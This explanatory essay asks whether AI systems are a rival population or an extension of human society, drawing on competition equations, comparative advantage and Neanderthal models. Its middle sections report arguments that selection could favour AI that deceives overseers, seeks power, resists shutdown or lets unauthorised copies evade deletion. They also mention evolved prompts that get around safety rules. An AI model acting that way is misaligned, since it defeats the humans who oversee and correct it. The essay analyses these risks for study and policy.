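# Is AI a rival population or an extension of human society?

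## What competitive exclusion and comparative advantage assume about humans and AI

Some writers treat artificial intelligence (AI) systems as a new population that competes with humans for energy, land and income. Others treat them as equipment, and so as part of human society, like ships and telephones. The choice affects which theories apply. Some arguments that AI will displace humans rest on competitive exclusion, the ecological principle that two populations cannot both persist indefinitely if the same resource limits both in the same way. In economics, a party has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to produce it than its trading partner does. This can be true even when the partner is better at producing everything, so economists use comparative advantage to explain why the weaker party can still gain from trade. Ecologists developed competitive exclusion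 for organisms that reproduce on their own, and economists developed comparative advantage for people and countries that own what they trade. People build AI systems, copy them, pay for them and switch them off, so it is not obvious that either theory applies to them.

### Butler's two positions

The English writer Samuel Butler argued both sides of this question in the 1860s. In June 1863, under the name Cellarius, he sent a letter titled "Darwin Among the Machines" (included in his *Canterbury Pieces*) to the Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler asked what creature would follow humanity as master of the earth, and answered that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". His main evidence was how quickly machinery had advanced, from the lever to the steamship Great Eastern, while animals and plants had barely changed. He expected machines eventually to treat people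 much as people treat horses and dogs, and on the whole kindly, because they would need human labour.

Butler also saw that machines' inability to breed weakened the analogy. People would have to help make new machines, feed them and repair them, and if humanity disappeared the machines "would be as badly off or even worse". He allowed that machines might one day acquire reproductive organs, since people had an interest in giving them some, and he pointed out that machines already helped to make other machines. He added that usefulness to humans had shaped machines as natural selection shapes plants and animals, which is closer to livestock breeding than to the evolution of a rival species. He still ended by calling for the destruction of every machine.

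Two years later Butler took the opposite view in *Lucubratio Ebria*, which the same newspaper printed in July 1865. He now described a machine as an extra limb that a person can put on and take off, and called it a mistake "to consider the machines as identities". An umbrella is an organ for wet weather, a pocket-book holds part of the memory, and a railway train is a foot that five hundred people may own at once. Natural selection still operates in this version, but on people together with their equipment. The plough and the ship became part of human society and were passed down with modifications. Butler concluded, half-jokingly, that the great division within humanity is between rich and poor, because the rich have more limbs. On this view, competition is between people, some better equipped than others, and the machines themselves do not compete with anyone.

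Butler gave both positions to invented writers in his satirical novel *Erewhon* in 1872. One fears the speed at which machines are changing, not any existing machine, and promises to show that machines only appear to lack a reproductive system. The other calls machines "extra-corporeal members" and worries that easier competition will let the human body waste away until a person is "nothing but soul and mechanism". Butler does not seem to have dropped either idea quickly. According to a preface to the novel, he rewrote and enlarged the 1863 letter for another paper in 1865, the year he called its thesis a mistake, and the view of machines as limbs eventually led him to the theory of his 1877 book *Life and Habit*.

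### Competitive exclusion

Butler had no way to work out what a contest between two populations would look like. The standard demonstration came from the Soviet biologist G. F. Gause, who grew single-celled *Paramecium* in test tubes in the early 1930s. In *The Struggle for Existence*, Gause started with one species alone. He put five *Paramecium caudatum* into half a cubic centimetre of nutrient medium and counted them every day for six days. Their number rose fast, then slowly, and levelled off near 375 by about the fourth day. Ecologists call such a ceiling the carrying capacity, K. Gause described the growth with the logistic curve, in which actual growth equals potential growth multiplied by the fraction of places still vacant, (K − N)/K, where N is the current number of individuals. The population achieved about 95 percent of its potential growth on the first day, when the tube held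 about 20 cells, and less than 2 percent on the fourth, when it held 369.

Gause then grew species in pairs. *P. caudatum* and *P. aurelia* each thrived alone, but when they shared a tube, *P. caudatum* died out. It survived when paired with *P. bursaria*. Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?* attributes the difference to diet. *P. caudatum* and *P. aurelia* both lived largely on bacteria floating in the medium, whereas *P. bursaria* ate mostly yeast. In *The influence of biologically conditioned media*, Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov (1934) found that *P. caudatum*, though it died out alongside *P. aurelia*, had the higher potential rate of increase, while *P. aurelia* tolerated waste products better. Which species had the advantage therefore depended on whether food or waste determined the outcome.

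To describe two species at once, Gause used equations that Vito Volterra had worked out in 1926 and Alfred Lotka had analysed further in 1932. Each is the logistic curve with one term added:

dN1/dt = r1 N1 (1 − (N1 + a12 N2) / K1)

dN2/dt = r2 N2 (1 − (N2 + a21 N1) / K2)

N1 and N2 are the sizes of the two populations, and dN1/dt and dN2/dt are the rates at which they change. r1 and r2 are the growth rates per head when resources are plentiful. K1 and K2 are the carrying capacities, the size of each population that the environment can support when the other is absent. The competition coefficient a12 measures how much each member of population 2 crowds population 1. If a12 is 0.5, each member of population 2 crowds population 1 half as much as an extra member of population 1 would. The coefficient a21 measures the effect of population 1 on population 2 in the same way.

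Suppose humans are population 1 and AI systems are population 2, with K1 = 100, K2 = 150 and a21 = 0.8. The units are arbitrary, and the values are illustrative, not estimates. We can find the outcome simply by letting one population fill the environment and checking whether a few members of the other could still increase in number.

If a12 = 0.9, an AI population at its ceiling of 150 uses up 0.9 × 150 = 135 human places. Only 100 exist, so a small human population shrinks. Humans at their ceiling of 100 use up 0.8 × 100 = 80 of the 150 AI places, leaving 70 open, so a small AI population grows. The AI population goes to 150 and the human population goes to zero.

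Now let a12 = 0.5. AI at its ceiling takes 75 human places and leaves 25, so humans can recover from low numbers, and AI can still do the same. Both persist. The formula for the resting point, which Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues (2018), in *Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals*, use for two human species, gives

N1 = (K1 − a12 K2) / (1 − a12 a21) = (100 − 75) / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 42

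N2 = (K2 − a21 K1) / (1 − a12 a21) = (150 − 80) / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 117

With the other values unchanged, AI excludes humans when a12 is above K1/K2, or two-thirds, and the two coexist when it is below. The growth rates r1 and r2 do not appear in that condition, which fits what happened to the fast-breeding *P. caudatum*. Coexistence is only modestly good for humans, who end up at 42 percent of the number they would reach alone. *Evolution equations with applications to population dynamics* (2021) describes another outcome, which occurs at other values. When each population crowds the other strongly enough, the one that starts with larger numbers survives. In this example, that would require a12 to exceed two-thirds and a21 to exceed 1.5.

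The assumption that matters most for AI is easy to miss because it is in the form of the equations, not the numbers. Each population has its own growth term. If N1, the human population, is zero in the second equation, the AI population still grows to 150. The only effect humans have in that equation is that each additional human slows AI's growth. This is right for two species of *Paramecium*, but for AI it would mean that engineers, power-station workers and paying customers only slow its growth.

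Researchers already use these equations for things that do not breed. *Civil Wars* (Affili, Dipierro and colleagues, 2020) mentions technology substitution as one application, and gives the example of two computer companies that sell to the same market. Each reinvests part of its profits, so it expands at a rate proportional to its size. A population therefore need not be alive to have a growth term, but a company's growth term stands for the activity of its staff and buyers. If humans supply r2, then r2 ought to fall as humans decline, and an equation that keeps it constant will give the wrong forecast in the important case, when humans are declining.

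The American ecologist Garrett Hardin (1960) stated the general result in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle* as "Complete competitors cannot coexist". It applies to two populations that do not interbreed, occupy the same niche (roughly, make their living in the same way) and share a territory, where one multiplies at least slightly faster than the other under those shared conditions. Hardin illustrated it with a bank that pays one depositor 2 percent compound interest and another 2.01 percent. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank takes one million, from each in proportion to his holdings. With yearly compounding, the ratio between the accounts doubles only about every 7,000 years, but nothing reverses the change, and eventually one man has everything. This result depends on each man having his own account, and could be different if one account grew only through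 payments from the other depositor.

Hardin acknowledged that nobody can test the competitive exclusion principle in isolation. If two similar species continue to live together, ecologists keep the principle and look for a hidden difference between their niches. He defended this practice by comparing the principle to Newton's first law of motion, which also makes no testable prediction until it is combined with other laws. He added a warning from the experiments of Thomas Park, who kept two species of flour beetle together in closed containers for more than a decade. One species always died out, but under some fixed conditions it was not always the same one. Because the principle can't be tested in isolation, a long period in which humans and AI both flourish would not refute it. Nor can the principle show that humans and AI are complete competitors, which would require evidence about humans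 and AI themselves.

### Neanderthals, modern humans and culture

The nearest thing to a human precedent is the disappearance of the Neanderthals, who were gone from Europe within about 5,000 years after modern humans arrived. In 2016 William Gilpin, Marcus Feldman and Kenichi Aoki applied the competition equations to this disappearance and added culture. As Wakano and colleagues describe the model, a larger population is more likely to produce innovations, and innovations raise the carrying capacity. Each species alone can then settle into one of two stable states, either many people with a high level of culture or few people with a low level.

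The main finding was that a small population with a high level of culture can exclude a larger one with a low level. Exclusion was more likely when populations grew faster than culture changed, or when the competition coefficients depended on the cultural gap between the populations. Feldman concluded in Stanford News' *Human culture, not smarts, may have overwhelmed Neanderthals, say Stanford researchers* (2016) that no mutation in the human brain was needed to explain the result.

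In the follow-up by Wakano and colleagues, the two species are identical in every parameter, including learning ability, and their niches overlap only in part. If one species has reached its high carrying capacity while the other remains at the low one, the first can exclude the second whenever the overlap is greater than the ratio of the low capacity to the high, which is again two-thirds for capacities of 100 and 150. Because the species are otherwise identical, which one survives can depend on their history alone.

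This strengthens the case for taking small newcomers seriously, since a carrying capacity that rises with know-how can outweigh an initial advantage in numbers. It is weaker evidence that competitive exclusion actually happened to a human species. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, modelled Neanderthal populations that were already small before modern humans arrived. They found that inbreeding, chance and the difficulty of reproducing in sparse populations might have been enough to drive Neanderthals extinct, even if they were not inferior to modern humans and did not compete with them. The 2018 model also leaves out interbreeding, which did occur, and any passing of skills between the species, which may have. That second omission limits the comparison with AI, because AI systems learn from human writing and people pick up techniques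 from AI systems.

### Comparative advantage

The economic argument is about whether the same unequal pair can both gain by trading with each other. David Ricardo gave the classic version in 1817, with England and Portugal trading cloth and wine. Here, one human and one AI system trade written reports and repairs to household machinery.

In a day the AI can write 20 reports or make 10 repairs, and the human can write 1 report or make 4 repairs, so the AI is better at both. But the AI gives up 2 reports for each repair it makes, while the human gives up only a quarter of a report. The human therefore has the comparative advantage in repairs, and both are better off if the human trades repairs for the AI's reports at any rate between a quarter of a report and 2 reports per repair.

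Suppose that without trade, the human and the AI each spend half the day on reports and half on repairs. With trade, the human does only repairs, while the AI spends 60 percent of its day on reports and 40 percent on repairs. The human then gives the AI 1.5 repairs in exchange for 1.5 reports.

| | Reports | Repairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI, without trade | 10 | 5 |
| Human, without trade | 0.5 | 2 |
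| AI, with trade | 10.5 | 5.5 |
| Human, with trade | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Both parties now have more of both goods, though neither works faster than before. The argument is sound, and it would hold even if the gap in ability were much larger, provided the two parties' relative costs still differed. But it depends on background conditions that are usually so ordinary in economics that textbooks skip over them.

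Comparative advantage assumes that each party owns its time and resources. If the AI, or whoever runs it, could take the human's tools and workshop, that might be more profitable than buying repairs. The argument also assumes that trade is voluntary, so either side can refuse an offer and go back to working alone. It promises only that nobody does worse than they would working alone, which means little to someone who can no longer do so, for instance because the land or energy they depended on now has another use. Finally, the argument assumes that the terms of trade don't affect how many humans or AIs there are. The table has one human and one AI both before and after the exchange. It leaves out any effect of income on how many children people can raise, and any effect of profit on how many copies of the AI someone decides to run.

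Even if all these assumptions hold, trade doesn't guarantee anyone a minimum income. At one report per repair, the human's full day of work is worth 4 reports. If food and shelter cost 5, the human gains from trade but still doesn't earn enough to live on. Economists disagree about how well the assumptions fit AI.

The ecological model drops two of the assumptions behind comparative advantage, secure ownership and fixed numbers. *Natural selection and Neanderthal extinction in a Malthusian economy* (Chu, 2022) shows how much depends on the ownership assumption. In its economic model, parents in two groups of hunter-gatherers choose how many children to have, so more food per head means faster population growth. The groups divide a fixed amount of land, and a parameter φ (phi) sets how strongly each group's share depends on its population. At φ = 0, each group holds half the land whatever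 its size, much as if it had a secure title. At φ = 1, a group's share of the land equals its share of the population.

At φ = 0 the populations do not affect each other and both persist. Between 0 and 1 both still persist, but their sizes become more unequal as φ rises. At φ = 1 one excludes the other. The size gap widens sharply near φ = 1. For example, one group might have a 10 percent edge in Chu's combined measure of productivity, labour, desire for children and how little it takes to raise them. If labour and land matter equally in hunting, Chu's formula makes that group 1.2 times the size of the other at φ = 0, about 1.5 times at φ = 0.5 and 6.7 times at φ = 0.9. At φ = 0.99 the ratio is about 190 million to one, which in any real population would mean the smaller group is extinct.

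Being better off does not protect a population in this model either. Chu notes that Neanderthals were probably the stronger hunters, and that modern humans could then have out-bred them only by putting more of their food into children and less into themselves. Neanderthals would have eaten better per person until they died out. Chu also describes a 2005 model by Horan and colleagues in which modern humans were biologically less efficient but won because they divided labour and traded among themselves. Trade made modern humans richer, which helped them displace the Neanderthals, who did not take part in it.

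### Natural selection and four models of AI

Writers who call AI a rival population often also mean that it evolves, but neither result shows whether it does. The usual test is the set of three conditions for natural selection that the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin gave in 1970: members of a population vary in their traits, offspring resemble their parents in those traits, and members with different traits leave different numbers of offspring. A set of things that meets all three conditions is a Darwinian population.

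AI systems plausibly meet Lewontin's conditions for evolution by natural selection, at least loosely. Models differ from one another, a copy of a model has the same weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its behaviour) as the original, and people run some models in far more copies than others. But dairy cattle and garden roses also meet the conditions, which don't specify who does the copying or who pays for it. A population can therefore evolve by natural selection without having a growth term that would still hold if its keepers were gone, so evidence that AI evolves is not yet evidence that the competition equations apply to it. Butler ran into the same difficulty in 1863, when he described machines as a race advancing on its own account but had to admit that they needed people to reproduce.

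Four models of AI differ on where its growth comes from. In the rival-population model, AI systems have their own growth term and compete with humans for shared resources. In the extension model, AI is part of human society's equipment, and its growth is a form of human growth. In the domesticated-population model, AI systems form an evolving population, but people control which of them reproduce, as breeders do with cattle. In the coupled-system model, the growth of humans and of AI each depends on the other's size and behaviour, whether that dependence helps both or harms one.

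## The case for treating AI as a rival population

Writers often use two arguments together to support the rival-population model. The first is an analogy with what humans have done to other animals, which concerns what happens when one side is more capable than the other. The second applies the theory of natural selection to AI, and concerns which systems spread and what traits the successful ones have.

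### The second-species argument

People often explain the danger of advanced AI by comparing it to a second intelligent species. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a wiki entry from a group that researches the future of AI ("x-risk" means existential risk, such as human extinction), breaks the comparison into premises:

1. Humans dominate other animals because humans have greater cognitive abilities. When people and animals want the same land, people usually get it.
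2. If another "species" appeared with greater cognitive abilities than ours, humans would lose control of the future, and the future would lose most of its value.
3. AI will become that species.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sums up the argument as "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans", though he adds that the logic is far from airtight. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the same concern the gorilla problem.

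Most of the standard objections are to the first premise. For example, elephants are much more intelligent than moths, but they don't clearly dominate them. A defender can reply that elephants and moths want almost none of the same things. That seems right, but then greater intelligence would threaten humans only where humans and AI need the same resource.

Pocket calculators are better than every human at arithmetic but have no power over anyone, so defenders of the rival-population view have to specify which abilities matter. In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo specified the abilities people use to keep control of the world, which presumably include planning, persuasion and running large organisations.

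A harder objection to answer is that humans owe their position to culture, not to individual brainpower. The Neanderthal models support this objection, since they show that a small population with a high level of culture could exclude a larger one that was no less intelligent. But Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects AI to have the advantage in culture too. A person can maintain perhaps 100 to 200 meaningful relationships, while an AI system might coordinate with thousands or millions of others at once. AI systems also start with a great deal of human culture. *Instrumental succession* (2026) compares training on human text to the inheritance of acquired characteristics, because the model absorbs the ways of using words that people have developed. So AI may still have the advantage, but because of culture rather than individual intelligence. However, people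 still have that culture too, and can use whatever AI systems add to it.

One objection to the second premise is that people can switch AI off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom replied in 2015 that chimpanzees and Neanderthals had good reasons to switch humanity off but never managed it, because humans anticipate threats and plan around them. The comparison is imperfect, since chimpanzees did not build humans or supply their food. The premise also assumes that AI systems would have different goals from people. Ngo makes this assumption explicit by predicting a loss of control only if AI systems "don't want to obey us".

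Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, came closest to describing competitive exclusion in 2017, when he wrote that two species will come into conflict if both want something that only one can have. His example was being the dominant species. But a species can lose dominance without being excluded. Gorillas lost control of their future long ago and still exist, largely because some people protect them. The second-species argument also doesn't involve reproduction. A single, very capable AI system that never copied itself could satisfy every premise. The argument therefore gives some reason to think of AI as a rival, but not as a population.

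### Hendrycks on natural selection among AI systems

The idea that artificial systems would form an evolving population is older than modern AI. In *Artificial Life* (1991), J. Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin predicted that within fifty to a hundred years people would design organisms that reproduce and evolve into something other than their original form. They expected this evolution to be extremely fast because reproduction would be partly under conscious control and would not have to wait for random mutations. They thought the result could be a disaster or humanity's finest creation.

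Farmer and Belin wrote about organisms that would reproduce. Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, gave the first full argument that natural selection would shape ordinary commercial and military AI, which people build and distribute. He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour.

For the first part, Hendrycks goes through Lewontin's three conditions. AI systems will vary because customers such as an army, an advertising firm and a private user will each adapt a general model to their own purposes. Variety is also useful because a group of different models usually gives more accurate answers than one model alone.

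Hendrycks's second condition is retention, meaning that each generation resembles the one before. Developers can copy a model exactly, modify it, or train a new model on its output. Even when they train a model from scratch, they reuse designs, data and training environments that worked before. Hendrycks stresses that "retention does not require reproduction". Alchemy developed into chemistry because people taught each other ideas and kept the useful ones, although ideas have no biological offspring.

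The third condition is that some variants spread more than others. For example, users left Internet Explorer as it became slow and incompatible with many sites, and Microsoft eventually replaced it with Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome. In the same way, people will adopt useful AI systems, but Hendrycks points out that they will also adopt systems that only appear useful, and will keep systems that are inconvenient to switch off.

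Companies and governments do the selecting. Suppose a company uses AI to write advertisements, and staff check every one. After a year without serious errors, the checks look like a waste of money, so the company drops them. It then asks the AI to design whole campaigns, and later gives it a bank account and the power to hire people. A competitor that keeps its checks has higher costs. Or suppose one company tells its AI not to break the law, while another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options, and will do better whenever a profitable crime would go undetected. Firms that use a dishonest AI grow and others copy them, so such AIs can spread without anyone wanting them to be dishonest. Hendrycks expects rivalry between countries to have the same effect.

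"Selfish" is used here as a technical term for behaviour that helps a system spread, often at others' expense, whether or not the system intends anything. Hendrycks compares this to male lions, which often kill cubs fathered by rivals and so have more cubs of their own. But he also says that an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly. By that standard, a dishwasher that replaces a kitchen porter is selfish. The claim is alarming only for the narrower set of traits Hendrycks has most in mind, such as deceiving people, seeking power and resisting shutdown.

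Evolution also produces cooperation, so Hendrycks considers whether the usual causes of cooperation would protect humans. Reciprocity works while each side has something to offer, but people would have little to offer much more capable systems. Group selection rewards groups whose members help each other, and a group made up only of AI systems might do better than a mixed one. Kin selection depends on relatedness. Biologists usually express the condition for helping a relative as

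r > C / B

where r is relatedness, C is the cost to the helper and B is the benefit to the relative. Full siblings have an r of one-half, so a gene for helping a sibling can spread if the benefit is more than twice the cost. Hendrycks observes that humans are more closely related to cows than to AI, which makes r close to zero. This is less clear if one accepts his broader view that evolution acts on information of all kinds, since a model trained on human writing shares a lot of information with people. Still, shared information would protect humans only if helping them also helped that information to spread.

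The argument is weakest where it infers selfish traits from selection by companies. Companies also want obedient products, and they can select for obedience. Boudry and Friederich develop this objection in *The Selfish Machine?* by comparing AI development to domestication. Hendrycks's main historical evidence is that developers moved from systems with rules people could inspect, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, to neural networks that nobody fully understands. That shows developers gave up transparency for performance, but it doesn't show that the systems became more selfish.

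### Selection when AI systems design their successors

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, later made parts of this argument more exact by modeling a future in which AI systems design the next generation while people control the computers. Each program proposes successors, with probabilities that depend only on the program. People then decide how much computing power to give each program's descendants, and this amount is the program's fitness. People can therefore choose only among the designs that the programs propose.

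In this model, a program's long-run success depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent, the geometric mean over many generations of its descendants' average fitness in each generation. A program therefore does best in the long run by designing programs that are good designers themselves. Suppose program A triples its share of computing power in the first generation, but its later descendants only maintain what they have. Program B and all its descendants multiply theirs by 1.5 each generation. If both start with one unit, A has 3 units after one generation and B has 1.5. After three generations, A still has 3 and B has about 3.4, and B's lead keeps growing.

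Harris also shows that evolution need not increase fitness. If each program has only one possible successor, fitness can follow any path, including a steady fall towards zero. But fitness rises to the highest reachable level if it has an upper limit and every program has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of descendants identical to itself.

The result most relevant to Hendrycks concerns deception. If people award computing power on their own judgement, a program may gain more of it both by being useful and by misleading them. When the two gains add together, selection favours both usefulness and deception. For example, a program that earns 7 points for real usefulness and 3 for deception beats an honest program that earns 9. Harris suggests awarding computing power on objective tests instead. This simple model leaves out communication between AI systems and any adjustment of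 their design strategies to what people do. But it shows that harmful traits could evolve while people still controlled every computer.

Bossens (2024), in *The Digital Ecosystem of Beliefs*, simulates humans and AI systems that spread messages on a social network. In the first experiments, AI agents communicate more, evolve faster and have more influence over the recommendation algorithm. The simulation can show what would follow from those advantages, but not whether real AI systems have them. It also measures how beliefs spread, not whether one population replaces another.

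### Evolvable AI

The fullest biological version of the argument is *Evolvable AI*, which evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and AI researcher Luc Steels published in the journal PNAS in April 2026. They call AI evolvable if its components, its learning rules and the conditions under which people deploy it can undergo Darwinian evolution. The components include a model's weights, but also prompts that people copy and improve, and adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves.

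Müller and colleagues distinguish two ways this could happen. In a breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce. In an ecosystem scenario, systems spread in an open environment, and whatever helps them spread becomes more common, whether people want it or not.

Breeding of this kind is already routine. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* lists several of the paper's examples. Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt improve prompts by repeatedly varying them and selecting the best. AutoML-Zero started from basic mathematical operations and evolved short programs that rediscovered central ideas in machine learning. Researchers have also used evolutionary search to find prompts that get around a model's safety rules.

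Much of the paper's case depends on how breeding could turn into an ecosystem, and one route is imperfect control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, compares this to bacteria evolving resistance to antibiotics. Suppose people try to delete 1,000 unauthorised copies of various AI systems, and 10 survive. If the survivors had a trait that helped them avoid deletion and can pass it on, most of the next generation will have it too. If they were lucky, or cannot make further copies, nothing evolves. Bacteria easily meet both conditions, but whether AI systems meet the second depends on how far they can copy themselves without people's help.

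AI could also become a rival because developers select for intelligence, the trait they value most, which may help a system deceive the people who are supposed to control it. Farmers who breed for larger fruit or more milk do not make their plants and animals better at escaping, so thousands of years of successful breeding are weaker evidence that people can control AI than they seem. But developers can also test for honesty and obedience and reject systems that lack them, so the outcome depends on how good those tests are.

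AI could be dangerous before it is smarter than people. The rabies virus has no intelligence, yet it changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. A population also does not need to be hostile to do great damage. The Brighter Side of News reports that Müller and colleagues cite cyanobacteria, microbes whose photosynthesis changed the Earth's atmosphere and made much of the planet uninhabitable for earlier forms of life.

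The paper's main experimental evidence comes from digital evolution, in which small programs copy themselves inside a computer. In Tierra, which the ecologist Tom Ray built more than thirty years ago, programs competed for memory and processor time, and Ray set no other goal. Some programs became parasites, losing the instructions for copying themselves and using their neighbours' instead. Resistant hosts evolved, followed by programs that exploited the parasites. Cooperative programs also appeared, and cheats invaded them. Avida, a later system, kept programs in separate, protected areas of memory and rewarded them for solving logic problems. In experiments with hosts and parasites, conflict between the two repeatedly led to more complex programs.

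Parasites seem to arise easily in such systems. *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism* describes a model in which mutations keep deleting part of a replicator's program. The damaged program can no longer copy others, but it still resembles a healthy replicator, so it may get past the defences replicators use to recognise parasites.

Tierra and Avida experiments typically begin with a replicating program that a person has written (*Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, 2025). Richards (2026), in *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, instead started with random 32-byte programs that could mutate and interact in pairs. Programs that evaluated a polynomial correctly got more chances to interact. Self-replication still appeared, and the pressure to do mathematics made compact, robust replicators emerge sooner. This is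 relevant to AI because a reward that a human chose, as in a breeder scenario, helped produce replication that nobody had written.

The experimenters gave all these programs memory and processor time, so none had to obtain hardware or pay for electricity. The programs were also tiny compared with a modern AI model. The experiments give good evidence that cheating and parasitism evolve once replicators share an open environment, but not that AI systems will enter one.

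If AI started to evolve in this way, it could change much faster than living things do. Developers can write a model's learned improvements into its successors, whereas an animal's offspring do not inherit what it learned. This is called Lamarckian inheritance, after the naturalist Lamarck, who thought that organisms pass on characteristics they acquire during life. Developers can also merge models or move an adapter from one to another, much as bacteria pick up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria. And a language model could identify a new function it needs and look for code that provides it, instead of relying on random mutation. Leading models take far too long to train for the millions or billions of AI generations that Hendrycks imagined in one human lifetime, but prompts, stored memories and adapters can change within minutes.

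Müller and colleagues conclude that AI reproduction must stay under complete, centralised human control, because they claim that anything less selects for systems that escape. They propose that developers should need human approval before a system can deploy or host itself, and that regulators should treat adapters and merged models as genetic material and track their origins. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want auditors to be able to check this. They would ask whether a system can create new instances of itself, whether its prompts, memories or code persist and pass to later versions, how those vary, what selects among them, and what access the system has to the outside world.

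The paper's largest claim is that evolvable AI could be a major transition in evolution, comparable to the origin of multicellular life. Szathmáry developed the concept of major transitions with John Maynard Smith in the 1990s. The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks, in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), replies that trends such as growing complexity and agents working in teams resemble changes that also occur on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that people still maintain AI. They disagree with the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who considers AI domesticated, about how close an ecosystem scenario is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry add that breeding under human control can also go wrong.

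### Copies, models and lineages

Calling AI a population requires saying what its members are. The most obvious candidates are running copies of models, and a popular model may have a great many working at once. The number of copies shows how successful a model has been. But copies of one model have identical weights and differ only in their instructions and in whatever they have stored while working, so selection among them has little variation to act on. That could change if agents keep long-term memories and people, or the agents themselves, copy the more successful agents together with those memories.

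Trained models vary, and people run some far more than others, which resembles natural selection. Ordinary training, however, is more like an individual animal's learning than the evolution of its species. Training and natural selection both keep what works, but each training step slightly adjusts one set of weights and replaces the old values, so there are no rival variants leaving different numbers of descendants.

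The main theorems in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) concern which distinctions about the world a language model must preserve to predict its training text as well as possible. They describe the best attainable result rather than how training proceeds. A separate extension to competition between models holds only under explicit assumptions about heredity, variation and selection in model lineages. The experiments test the theory on very small models, so they don't show that commercial models evolve this way.

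The best candidate for what evolves is therefore a lineage, a series of models in which weights, data or training methods pass from one to the next with changes. Biologists also distinguish replicators, whose information gets copied, from the "vehicles" that replicators build and that interact with the environment. *Evolution at the Origins of Life?* traces these terms to Richard Dawkins, while the philosopher David Hull preferred "interactors" to "vehicles". In AI, the weights, code and prompts are roughly the replicators, and a running copy is the vehicle. AI lineages are less tidy than animal ones, because a merged model has several parents and a company can borrow a training method from a competitor.

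This makes the competition equations hard to apply to AI, because selection acts on lineages while running copies use up the resources. A model stored on a disk needs almost no electricity, but running copies need a lot. Suppose people run a million copies, all from lineage A, and a year later run a million equally demanding copies, all from lineage B. Selection among the lineages has been as strong as it could be, yet AI uses no more electricity than before and leaves humans no less. N2 in the equations would have to count running copies, or the computing power they use, and we can't predict whether that number will grow from evidence about which lineages succeed.

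### Evolving with human help

A population that needs help to reproduce can still evolve, as cattle and roses show. Viruses evolve quickly although they cannot copy themselves without a host cell, and farmers have changed maize enormously although it depends on people to separate and sow its seeds. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* describes an even closer example from computer science, neuroevolution, in which researchers evolve populations of neural networks. A separate algorithm copies each network's encoding and adds the mutations, but the networks still vary, inherit traits and differ in success, so they are a Darwinian population. Any AI lineages that meet these conditions are Darwinian populations too, even if people do all the copying.

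Even if AI spreads only because people copy it, the results may be bad for humans. Hendrycks gives the example of Nazism, an ideology that spread only because people taught it to each other and that led millions of its followers to their deaths. People could spread a harmful AI lineage in the same way, especially if it benefited each user a little but harmed others.

But the examples that show AI could evolve with human help do not show that it would compete with humans. In the competition equations, each population reduces the other's growth. Maize and people have increased each other's growth, since more maize has fed more people, who have planted more maize. Rabies harms its hosts, but as a parasite it cannot outlast all of them. Cyanobacteria are a better example of a rival, because they lived on sunlight and water and did not need the organisms they displaced. AI could meet Lewontin's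 conditions and resemble any of the three.

The mathematics of selection mostly describes each type's share of a population. In the standard biological model that Harris starts from, fitness and mutation determine these shares, while the population's total size can depend on outside factors such as resources. One can therefore predict that deceptive systems will make up a growing share of all AI without knowing whether AI as a whole will grow at humans' expense.

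Müller and colleagues connect evolution with displacement by arguing that AI and humanity share resources, so an efficient self-replicating system will eventually divert some that people need to survive. AI and people clearly do share electricity and land, but the prediction assumes a system that replicates efficiently by itself. When a company outbids a town for electricity today, people have chosen to build the data centre and other people are paying to use it. One could call that competition between humans and AI, or equally between some humans and others.

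Sharing resources does not always lead one population to exclude another. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, an opinion article from just after the 2023 AI Safety Summit, points out that bacteria survived the arrival of animals and plants, and that some found new places to live inside them. Unlike humans, machines do not need oxygen or food, so the two might be able to live in different places.

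The same article gives a scenario in which humans do lose. AI runs two countries whose human citizens no longer contribute anything important to the economy. One country devotes itself to its citizens' pleasures. The other spends less on people and more on resources and technology, becomes stronger, and may eventually conquer the first and dispense with its own humans. Competition between the countries is enough to cause this, even if the AI systems don't hate anyone or want to replicate. But the scenario only works once people are no longer needed, because until then a country that neglected its people would be neglecting the workers who keep its AI running.

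## The case for treating AI as an extension of human society

If AI depends on workers, owners and paying customers, it may be simpler not to call it a rival. Butler took this view in 1865, when he described machines as limbs that people put on and take off. Modern writers have developed it in several ways that are easy to confuse. One draws on the extended phenotype, evolutionary biologists' term for things such as dams and nests that animals build under the influence of their genes. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity. The political scientist Henry Farrell and his co-authors compare it to libraries and markets. Each view rests on different evidence, so one could be wrong while the others are right.

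### Extended phenotypes

An organism's phenotype is its set of observable traits, such as size, colour and behaviour. In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), Richard Dawkins argued that biologists should count every effect a gene has on the world as part of the phenotype, whether inside the body or outside it. A beaver's dam is the usual example. Genes influence how a beaver builds, a better dam helps its family survive, and the genes behind better dams become more common. The same reasoning applies to parasites whose genes change their hosts' behaviour.

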